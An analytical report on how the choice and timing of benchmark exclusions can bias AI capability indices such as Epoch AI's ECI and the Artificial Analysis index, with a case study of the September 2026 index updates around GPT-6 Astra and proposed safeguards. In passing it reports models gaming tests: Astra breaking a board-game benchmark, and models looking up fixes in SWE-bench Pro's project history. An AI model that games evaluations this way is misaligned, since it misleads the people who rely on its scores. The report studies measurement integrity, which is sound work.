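The paper's choice of start date had a much larger effect than the typical random removal. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier benchmark scores, estimated growth fell by almost a quarter.

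| Data | Growth in units a year | Published 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, from 2023 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Random selections of benchmarks, from 2023 | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| All benchmarks, with earlier data added | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

The first and third ranges are confidence intervals around a fitted line, while the second is the spread across selections. The growth rate of 0.42 is lower than the rates from about 97% of the random selections.

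Both slopes, 0.55 and 0.42, are valid. They differ because progress was slower before 2024, so a straight line that starts earlier is less steep. The researchers prefer the later start because they have only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022 and consider those models less useful for forecasting. They describe the findings with the earlier data as similar overall. There is still evidence of a speed-up in 2024, though growth rises by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.95. The forecast for the frontier three years ahead drops from about 4.5 units to 3.8.

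Many of the suspect benchmarks are old, so deleting MMLU and GSM8K could leave some early models with too few scores to qualify. The trend would then start later and growth would look faster, even if neither benchmark had distorted any score.

Ho and colleagues also varied the minimum number of benchmarks per model, the anchor and the shape of the curve. Changing the minimum or the anchor left the capability estimates much the same, although a lower minimum produced more outliers. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). Ho and colleagues didn't report a growth rate for any of these variants, so it isn't clear how much the shape of the curve affects the trend.

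### Later tests on the Epoch index

Epoch AI's two-segment trend breaks in April 2024. To measure the trend's uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models in its data up to December 2025, at random and with replacement, and refitted the line each time.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
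| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

Two segments described the frontier better than one line in about 80% to 90% of 2,000 such draws, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised extra parameters. This is decent evidence that the speed-up doesn't depend on one or two models. But Epoch AI varied the models and not the benchmarks, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about which benchmarks belong in the index.

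That uncertainty is probably largest for the earliest models. Four of the 17 record-holders (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) date from 2021 and 2022. Their index values have uncertainty intervals 18 to 33 points wide, and Epoch AI advises caution with values from before 2023. Each of these models has few scores, so removing one old benchmark could shift its index value by several points. Refitting the two-segment line to Epoch AI's published values, with the break at the same date, gives an idea of the effect.

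| Change to the four earliest record-holders | Growth before the break | Growth after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| None | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| 5 points higher | 6.1 | 15.7 | 2.6 |

Growth since 2024 hardly changes, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on these four models. A dispute about old benchmarks therefore matters more for claims that progress has accelerated than for estimates of the current rate. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 data, which supports the existence of a speed-up but doesn't establish its size.

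Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting a speed-up on artificial data that contained none. It detected one 38% of the time on average, which is another reason for caution. They had set the threshold at a doubling of the growth rate, and the ratio in the real data was 1.95, just below it.

#### Different benchmarks, different trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared trends on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index computed from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The WeirdML index showed none, and a single straight line fitted it best.

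Whether Epoch AI found an acceleration depended on which benchmarks it used. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

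The comparison gives no reason to attribute the WeirdML result to leaks inflating the other trends rather than to a difference in skills. The mathematics index doesn't settle the question, because it used MATH Level 5, where Epoch AI suspects leakage, and FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had not yet corrected. To test whether its choice of trend line depended on a few data points, Epoch AI dropped single models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether another curve then predicted later results better. It didn't drop benchmarks from the ECI or the mathematics index.

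#### Refits with a new method

Barry described the move to a Bayesian fit in November 2026. Epoch AI's account of the method covers the noise estimate for each benchmark and the checks that the calculation has settled on a stable answer, but it doesn't include a refit with benchmarks removed.

Epoch AI's published values from different months give a rough sense of how much a refit can change the results. o3-pro was 2.0 points above o3 in the December 2025 data, but only 0.45 points above it in the September 2026 data. New scores, new benchmarks and changes in method could all have contributed, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them. Growth estimates for recent models were similar, at about 15 points a year in the first analysis and 14 in the second, although the second covers only reasoning models.

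Epoch AI's domain versions of the index come closer to a removal test. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the models' scores using only one field's benchmarks. But it also gives every version the general index's overall pace, so the versions can't show whether growth depends on the field.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic built its own version of the index to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, this version combines internal and external benchmarks on a common scale. A trend that relies on unpublished tests is less exposed to leaks from the public web, but outsiders can't remove a benchmark and recompute the growth rate.

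Anthropic removed random fifths of the benchmarks, and also whole families of them. Neither test targeted benchmarks in which an audit had found leaks or wrong answer keys. The family test could still be informative if one family contained most of the suspect benchmarks.

Anthropic's published range of speed-up factors comes from splitting the trend at different dates, not from using different sets of benchmarks, so it doesn't show how removing benchmarks would change the speed-up factor.

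### No published removal of the suspect benchmarks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a composite capability index's growth rate both with and without its leaked or flawed benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* refits its capability scale on new anchors to check for leakage, but its purpose is to measure prices.

The ECI still includes the suspect benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, MMLU, GSM8K and MATH Level 5 are all on Epoch AI's current list, which it generates from the same settings as the index. The list has 59 benchmarks, up from the 41 in Epoch AI's overview.

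The correction of FrontierMath comes closest to a targeted change. The index now uses only the corrected score for models with results on both versions, and rescales the original score for models without a corrected one. Epoch AI could therefore compare the index's growth rates under three fits: with the original scores, with those scores rescaled for the known error rate, and with the corrected scores. This comparison would show how much a 42% repair to one benchmark matters in an index of this size, and whether rescaling is a good substitute for fixing the problems, but Epoch AI hasn't published it.

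The published removals don't confirm that the effect is small for a group of benchmarks that share the same flaw. It could well be small, since any one of the 59 benchmarks has limited influence and the fit absorbs many regular distortions, but this is inferred from how the index works.

### The open-weights gap in the Artificial Analysis index

Changes to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are evidence that the choice of benchmarks can move models relative to each other. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5.0 in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. On version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

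Readers can trace most of the new gap to particular benchmarks using the published scores. Each benchmark contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores.

| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
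| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Other five benchmarks | 50% | – | – | Less than 2 |

The four named benchmarks account for at least 11 of the 12 points. All four entered the index in version 5.0, as new tests or harder versions of old ones. On the other half of the index, the two models are less than 4 points apart on average, close to the old gap.

Part of the widening is probably a change of scale. Version 5.0 also spreads out a single model's results at different effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. Between the lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5.0, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 and 20. If the 3-point gap between models had stretched by the same factors, it would have become 4 to 6 points. The remaining 6 to 8 points would need another explanation, though gaps between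 models may not stretch in the same way as gaps between effort settings.

The gap depends even more on how an open-weights model is defined. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released the model's weights when Artificial Analysis published the results. The best score among models with released weights was 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

#### Why the change doesn't measure leakage

The gap doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because Artificial Analysis changed too much at once. The new tests are harder, cover different skills and are more often private, and any of these differences could favour Claude.

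The large gaps on the public HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are only weak evidence against leakage, because models have had little time to train on the newest public questions.

The published figures allow a targeted removal for only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on it with 67%, but could also state many of its hidden test rules. Dropping the benchmark and redistributing its 10% weight would widen the gap by which Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 from 12 points to at least 13.3. Some of Kimi's lead on the benchmark may be real skill, so the increase doesn't measure how much knowing the rules inflated its score.

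#### Why it doesn't measure growth

Both gaps describe the models available in October 2026. Calculating a growth rate requires scores from at least two dates, computed with the same version of the index. Suppose version 5.0 lowered the score of the best open-weights model by 9 points relative to the leader. If it would have had the same effect on the best open-weights model of a year earlier, the growth of open-weights models relative to the leaders would be the same in both versions. If it would not have changed the older model's relative score, that growth would be 9 points a year lower in version 5.0. The October scores are compatible with either case.

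The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots against release date, is better suited to the question. Refitting it on a fixed list of models, without the four benchmarks in the table, would show whether those benchmarks change the growth rate as much as they change the gap.

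## Exclusions chosen after the results are known

Whoever first publishes a growth rate without the suspect benchmarks will have to decide which ones are suspect, and will probably see several possible growth rates before deciding. Seeing those rates first can bias the result even if they are honest and have a good reason for every exclusion.

### How defensible choices add up to a bias

Suppose an index grows by 12 points a year and six of its benchmarks, A to F, have known flaws. Removing A, B or C would raise growth by about 2% each, and removing D, E or F would lower it by about 2% each. Removing all six leaves growth near 12. A builder who removes only A, B and C gets about 12.7, and one who removes only D, E and F gets about 11.3. Both can point to a real flaw in every benchmark they removed. Keeping or removing each of the six gives 64 possible versions of the index, and readers who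 see only the published one can't tell how many the builder looked at.

The random removals by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Their 95% range for growth, 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 (the width of 0.21 divided by 3.92). The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A builder who tried 20 independent sets of benchmarks and published the highest growth rate would therefore overstate growth by about 0.10 units a year on average, reporting 0.64 instead of 0.54.

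In practice, the results of different exclusion choices aren't independent, because most builders would consider excluding the same few benchmarks and any two versions of the index share most of their data. If the results of any two choices have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent.

| Choices compared | Average excess if independent | Average excess with a correlation of 0.7 |
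|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 units a year | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Even with a correlation of 0.7, the highest of 20 choices is about 10% too high. The excess would be smaller if the builder considered removing only one or two benchmarks, because growth would vary less between versions.

A builder can bias the result without comparing all the options. Suppose a builder believes that growth is at least 0.60 units a year, takes any lower figure as a sign that a bad benchmark is still in the data, and keeps adjusting the list until the figure looks right. Each independent attempt has about a 13% chance of exceeding 0.60, so the builder has an even chance of exceeding it within five attempts. The builder may remember this only as fixing errors. The problem wouldn't show up in the usual confidence interval, which is calculated as if the final list of benchmarks had been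 the only one tried.

### Why surprising results get more scrutiny

Audits take time, so people tend to check the benchmarks whose results look wrong. They look for tests that reject correct answers when scores stall, and for leaks when scores suddenly jump. In October 2026, for example, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. A model that exploited the same weakness but got an ordinary score would probably have attracted less attention.

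Checking odd results first is sensible, since a surprising score is some evidence of a fault, but it can bias a growth rate even if every audit is accurate. Suppose ten equally weighted benchmarks grow by an average of 12 points a year, the slowest three by 3, 6 and 8. Each benchmark has a 50% chance of failing an audit, whatever its growth. If the builder audits all ten and drops the failures, growth stays at 12 on average. If the builder audits only the slowest three, growth rises to 13.2 on average, and to 14.7 if all three fail. It rises because only slow-growing benchmarks can be dropped, while about half of the seven faster ones are also faulty and stay in the index.

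The bias would go the other way if builders mostly investigated benchmarks with fast-rising scores for leaks. Its direction therefore depends on which results surprise the builder enough to question them, such as a plateau when they expected rapid progress or a jump when they expected a slowdown.

### GPT-6 Astra and the September 2026 updates

The clearest recent dispute over timing concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on version 4.1.1 of the index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the next day and version 4.3 on 7 September.

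| Version | Date | Astra's lead over Sol | Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 3 September | 0 points (61 and 61) | 5 points behind |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 4 points | Behind, in second place |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 6 points (53 and 47) | Level at 53 |

OpenAI's progress from one flagship model to the next thus went from nothing to 6 points in four days, though neither model had changed.

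Astra's first score had caused some surprise. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reported that the score placed Astra joint fifth among 202 models, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was calling the model a generational leap and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that artificial general intelligence had arrived. A Reddit user asked how far anyone could trust a benchmark that scored Astra and Sol equally. The South Korean government had also used the index in a competition to select national AI models. Motif 3 had the highest index score in the second round, 47, but was eliminated on the overall assessment amid complaints about tuning models to benchmarks.

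#### The critics and the builder

Critics of the update objected that Artificial Analysis had changed its index after a result that many people found implausible, and doubted that it would have done so after a plausible one. They didn't necessarily think the new tests were worse, and some agreed that the old index had underrated Astra. If a builder revises an index whenever it contradicts popular opinion, the index will tend to match that opinion and stop being independent evidence. In this case, some of that opinion came from executives with a financial interest in Astra's success.

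Artificial Analysis described the timing differently when it announced version 4.2, writing that it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during major model launches. It said it released some of those updates early because the frontier had moved so quickly in the previous weeks. Three days later, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

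#### Where Astra's lead came from

The published figures account for about half of the lead that appeared in version 4.2. The table multiplies the difference between Astra and Sol on each benchmark by the change in that benchmark's weight. This assumes that both Elo-based tests, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, used today's conversion of 100 Elo points to 5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Astra compared with Sol | Weight in 4.1.1 | Weight in 4.2 | Points added to Astra's lead |
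|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | +85 Elo | 0% | 15% | 0.6 |
| GDP.pdf | +5.0 percentage points | 0% | 10% | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | +41 percentage points | 4% | 5% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 percentage points | 8% | 10% | 0.1 |
| GDPval-AA | −80 Elo | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |

The two new tests contributed about 1.1 points, and the new weights on existing tests contributed about 0.9. The tests may have been in preparation for months, but a builder can change weights in minutes. The weight changes do fit the stated aim of giving private tests more weight, since AA-Omniscience is mostly private and GDPval-AA is public.

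In version 4.3, Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sol scored 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, this 19.2-point gap accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead. Artificial Analysis also replaced the software that lets models work on the tasks, so the new tasks aren't the only possible cause.

#### What outsiders can establish

The builder's claim of long preparation is credible. Artificial Analysis links to research papers on AutomationBench and GDP.pdf from April and July 2026, so both tests existed well before Astra's release. Version 5, released on 27 October, also had the larger private share promised in the September announcement.

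Artificial Analysis also clearly knew some of the relevant results. The article of 3 September reported that Astra had gained about 80 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and lost about 80 on GDPval-AA. The next day, AA-Briefcase entered the index and GDPval-AA lost half its weight. Artificial Analysis has also acknowledged that it had been holding updates back, so the timing was a choice.

Outsiders can't tell whether version 4.2 would have appeared on 4 September if Astra had scored 65. They also can't tell whether Artificial Analysis had settled the weights before it saw Astra's results, though a dated copy of the planned weights from August would show this.

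Another index suggests that the update improved the ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sol at 162, a gap of about three and a half months of progress at the September trend of 14 points a year. So version 4.1.1 had probably underrated Astra. But a change can improve an index and still be badly timed, because the same method could make the index worse the next time a correct result looks implausible.

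The article of 3 September named four tests on which Astra did worse than Sol: GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR. Critics could also point out that all four had left the index by the end of October. Of the nine benchmarks in version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped five without keeping newer versions of them. A random choice of five would have included all four about 4% of the time.

This is weak evidence of bias, because such a pattern is easy to find by searching the record afterward. A test on which a stronger model scores lower may also be noisy or nearly saturated, which would be a good reason to drop it. OpenAI also did not finish first. On version 5, Artificial Analysis reported 58 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for Astra.

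An exclusion affects a growth rate mainly by changing which models count as the frontier. Astra set a new record on Epoch AI's index, but in version 4.1.1 it was 5 points below the record and would not have counted as a frontier model.

### When a developer retires a benchmark

Developers have a more direct interest in which benchmarks stay in use, because their own models are scored on them. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after the best score had risen only 6 points in six months. Its audit covered tasks that its own model often failed, so the audit was likely to find faults that made models look weaker than they are.

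The evidence can still be sound, whatever OpenAI's motives. Anyone can open the pylint task and see that its tests import a function that the description never mentions. Some of the evidence was also unflattering to OpenAI, which wrote that it had first noticed signs of leakage in its own models.

A developer's interests are more likely to affect which benchmark it audits, which faults it looks for and when it publishes. OpenAI could have audited SWE-bench Verified in 2025, when scores were rising quickly, and included tasks that its models always solved. Index builders can use OpenAI's list of faulty tasks without accepting its conclusion that the whole benchmark should be dropped, and can check the remaining tasks themselves.

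OpenAI's interests are also mixed. High scores help it sell a model, but it also uses its measurements of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, high scores can mean more safety work. When OpenAI recommended privately written tests, it gave its own GDPval as an example, but Astra later did worse than Sol on the version that Artificial Analysis runs.

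The timing of an exclusion can bias an index even if the developer is right about the benchmark's faults. Progress on almost every benchmark slows as scores approach the maximum. If builders replace each benchmark at that point with one on which scores are still rising quickly, a weighted average will keep showing rapid growth regardless of the underlying pace. A latent-scale index is less prone to this bias if the builder keeps the old scores.

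Index builders have interests of their own. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of version 5 of its index, and it benefits if people regard its tests as important. The index also has to look plausible to its users. Epoch AI also develops some of the benchmarks in its own index, including FrontierMath, so it has to judge its own work when one of them turns out to be faulty.

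### Safeguards and their costs

The most obvious safeguard is to write the exclusion rule before seeing the growth rate. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria and a process for retiring or updating benchmarks, ideally involving their creators, governments, academics and industry panels. A broad group makes it harder for one party to decide the outcome in its own interest, but it takes longer to agree, and companies on an industry panel may have models in the ranking.

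Besides the permitted share of faulty items, a rule should state how reviewers select the items, who settles disagreements and where the freed weight goes. In the earlier FrontierCode example, growth rose or fell depending on where that weight went. For benchmarks already in use, the builder can no longer write a rule without knowing the scores, but can at least publish it before recomputing the growth rate and apply it to every benchmark in the index.

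#### Equal audits and blind decisions

Auditing every benchmark to the same standard removes the bias towards surprising results, but it takes a lot of work. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks, so reviewing 100 random items from each would mean 5,900 reviews. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every item, the audit would take about three person-years. AI agents can do much of the first pass, though people still have to check what they flag.

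An easier option is to audit the suspicious benchmarks and a few randomly chosen ones. If the random ones are faulty just as often, removing only the suspicious ones would select benchmarks more by their results than by their quality.

The people who decide on exclusions could also work without seeing how models rank. One team would review the questions and answer keys, and another would compute the index only after the first had made its decisions. But model results help reviewers find faults. A question that every strong model answers in the same "wrong" way should be rechecked. Reviewers could still use such results if someone replaced the models' names and release dates with random codes, although they might recognise the best model from its scores.

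#### Announced dates and sealed plans

If Artificial Analysis had announced in August that it would update the index on 4 September, critics would have had much less reason to connect the update with Astra. Updating on regular dates, such as the first day of each quarter, would have the same effect. But a fault discovered just after one date would stay in the index for three months, and an update may still coincide with a major launch.

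Announcing the contents as well as the date would give developers time to prepare their models for the new tests. To avoid this, a builder can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but any later edit to the file would produce a different code. When the builder later publishes the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. This takes very little effort and would have settled whether the September weights came before Astra's results. A builder could still publish hashes of several plans and reveal only one, so the builder should number the plans and publish them all.

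#### Old versions alongside new ones

A builder can freeze the old version of an index and keep running new models on it for a while, so readers can see how much of a change comes from the models and how much from the new formula. Artificial Analysis could do this because it keeps internal copies of its test data, but it would have to run every new model on both versions, and Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task on version 4.3. Old versions also become less useful as their tests saturate or leak, so the overlap only needs to last until enough models have both scores.

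An index that tracks progress over time needs old models as much as new ones. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched from the Artificial Analysis index to Epoch AI's in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index covered only the newest models and could no longer show the earlier years. Running a small, fixed group of old models on each new version would link it to earlier versions at a modest cost, as long as the models' developers still offer them.

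If the builder publishes two results side by side, people can quote whichever they prefer, so the builder should say in advance which one is the headline figure.

#### Reporting every defensible result

An index builder can compute growth under every defensible list of exclusions instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. The builder lists the disputed decisions and the reasonable options for each, then runs the calculation for every combination.

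Keeping or dropping each of six disputed benchmarks gives 64 versions of an index. Fitting each version with two start dates takes 128 fits, and applying four definitions of the frontier to each fit gives 512 growth rates. At five seconds a fit, this takes about 11 minutes. The builder then reports the lowest, middle and highest growth rates and shows where the headline figure falls. In the example with benchmarks A to F, the 64 versions range from about 11.3 to 12.7 points a year, so a reader who saw that range would know that a published figure of 12.7 was the highest available.

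The results of a multiverse analysis depend on which options are listed. A builder can widen the range of results by including weak options or narrow it by leaving out awkward ones, so the list also needs a date and reasons. It should include choices unrelated to flawed benchmarks, such as the start date, which changed growth more than most of the random removals did in the study by Ho and colleagues. The range isn't a confidence interval, and the middle result isn't necessarily the best estimate, because many combinations may differ only in trivial ways. If every version contains the same undetected leak, all the results will be wrong in the same direction.

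### The objection that fixed rules are too slow

Benchmarks can become unreliable within weeks, and no rule can list every fault in advance. A rule about answer keys and training data, for example, wouldn't have covered models that looked up fixes in SWE-bench Pro's project history during the test. A builder who knows about such a problem and keeps the benchmark until the next quarterly review publishes scores they believe are wrong. *Deprecating Benchmarks* also warns that, without a requirement to reassess benchmarks, people keep using bad ones out of inertia.

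This objection is strong for rankings, because leads can be small and someone choosing a model this week can't wait for a review. A leak that adds 8 points to a model's score on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks adds 0.8 points to its index score, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only 1 point in version 5.

Correcting growth rates is less urgent. A builder who removes the leaked scores three months later can recompute the whole trend without the error. Little depends on the exact growth rate in the meantime, especially since a trend over several years changes slowly.

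Builders can also separate suspension from exclusion. They could suspend a benchmark as soon as they find a serious problem, publish the index with and without it, and complete a full audit by the next scheduled date. If the audit didn't confirm the problem, the benchmark would return automatically. Without automatic return, a builder could use emergency suspensions to avoid the rule.

### Safeguards in use at Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

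Neither organisation has published a rule for when a flawed benchmark should leave its index, but each uses some of the other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule written in advance | For models with too few scores and for overlapping FrontierMath versions, but not for flawed benchmarks | None published |
| Equal audits | Benchmark Reviews began in October 2026 | Repairs individual tests, with no published common audit |
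| Decisions made without seeing rankings | None described | None described |
| Announced dates | Updates the data periodically | Announced version 5 in advance, without a date |
| Frozen old versions | Refits the whole index | Keeps a version history and still runs some dropped tests |
| Old and new results together | Not routinely | Some comparisons when it changes versions |
| Range over defensible exclusions | Random removals in the 2025 paper only | None published |

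Epoch AI has less room to adjust its results after seeing them because its procedure is more mechanical. According to Epoch AI, the fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or developers, and every fit has to meet the same technical standards. But people still decide which benchmarks to add and which models to test, and they know the current rankings when they do. Epoch AI now leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too little data on them. This is reasonable, but it can change the growth rate more than removing a disputed benchmark would.

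The index lacks an audit that treats all its benchmarks equally, and the Benchmark Reviews could become one. But the first eight reviews would cover only 14% of the index's 59 benchmarks, even if all eight reviewed benchmarks were in it. Epoch AI also hasn't said how it will use the grades in the index.

Artificial Analysis documents its changes in more detail, with weights and reasons for many of them, but its version history gives only the month for changes since version 4.0. It therefore doesn't show that versions 4.2 and 4.3 were three days apart, or that version 4.2 came a day after Astra's first score.

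Outsiders can do some of the missing work. They can test other weights on the Artificial Analysis index using only the models' scores on each benchmark, not the private questions. For Epoch AI's index, they can refit the scale on any subset of the public scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said it planned to let users define their own subsets of benchmarks. Such a tool would make it easy to run a multiverse analysis, but also to search for a subset that gives a preferred growth rate. It should therefore display the range of growth rates across all subsets next to the rate for the user's subset.
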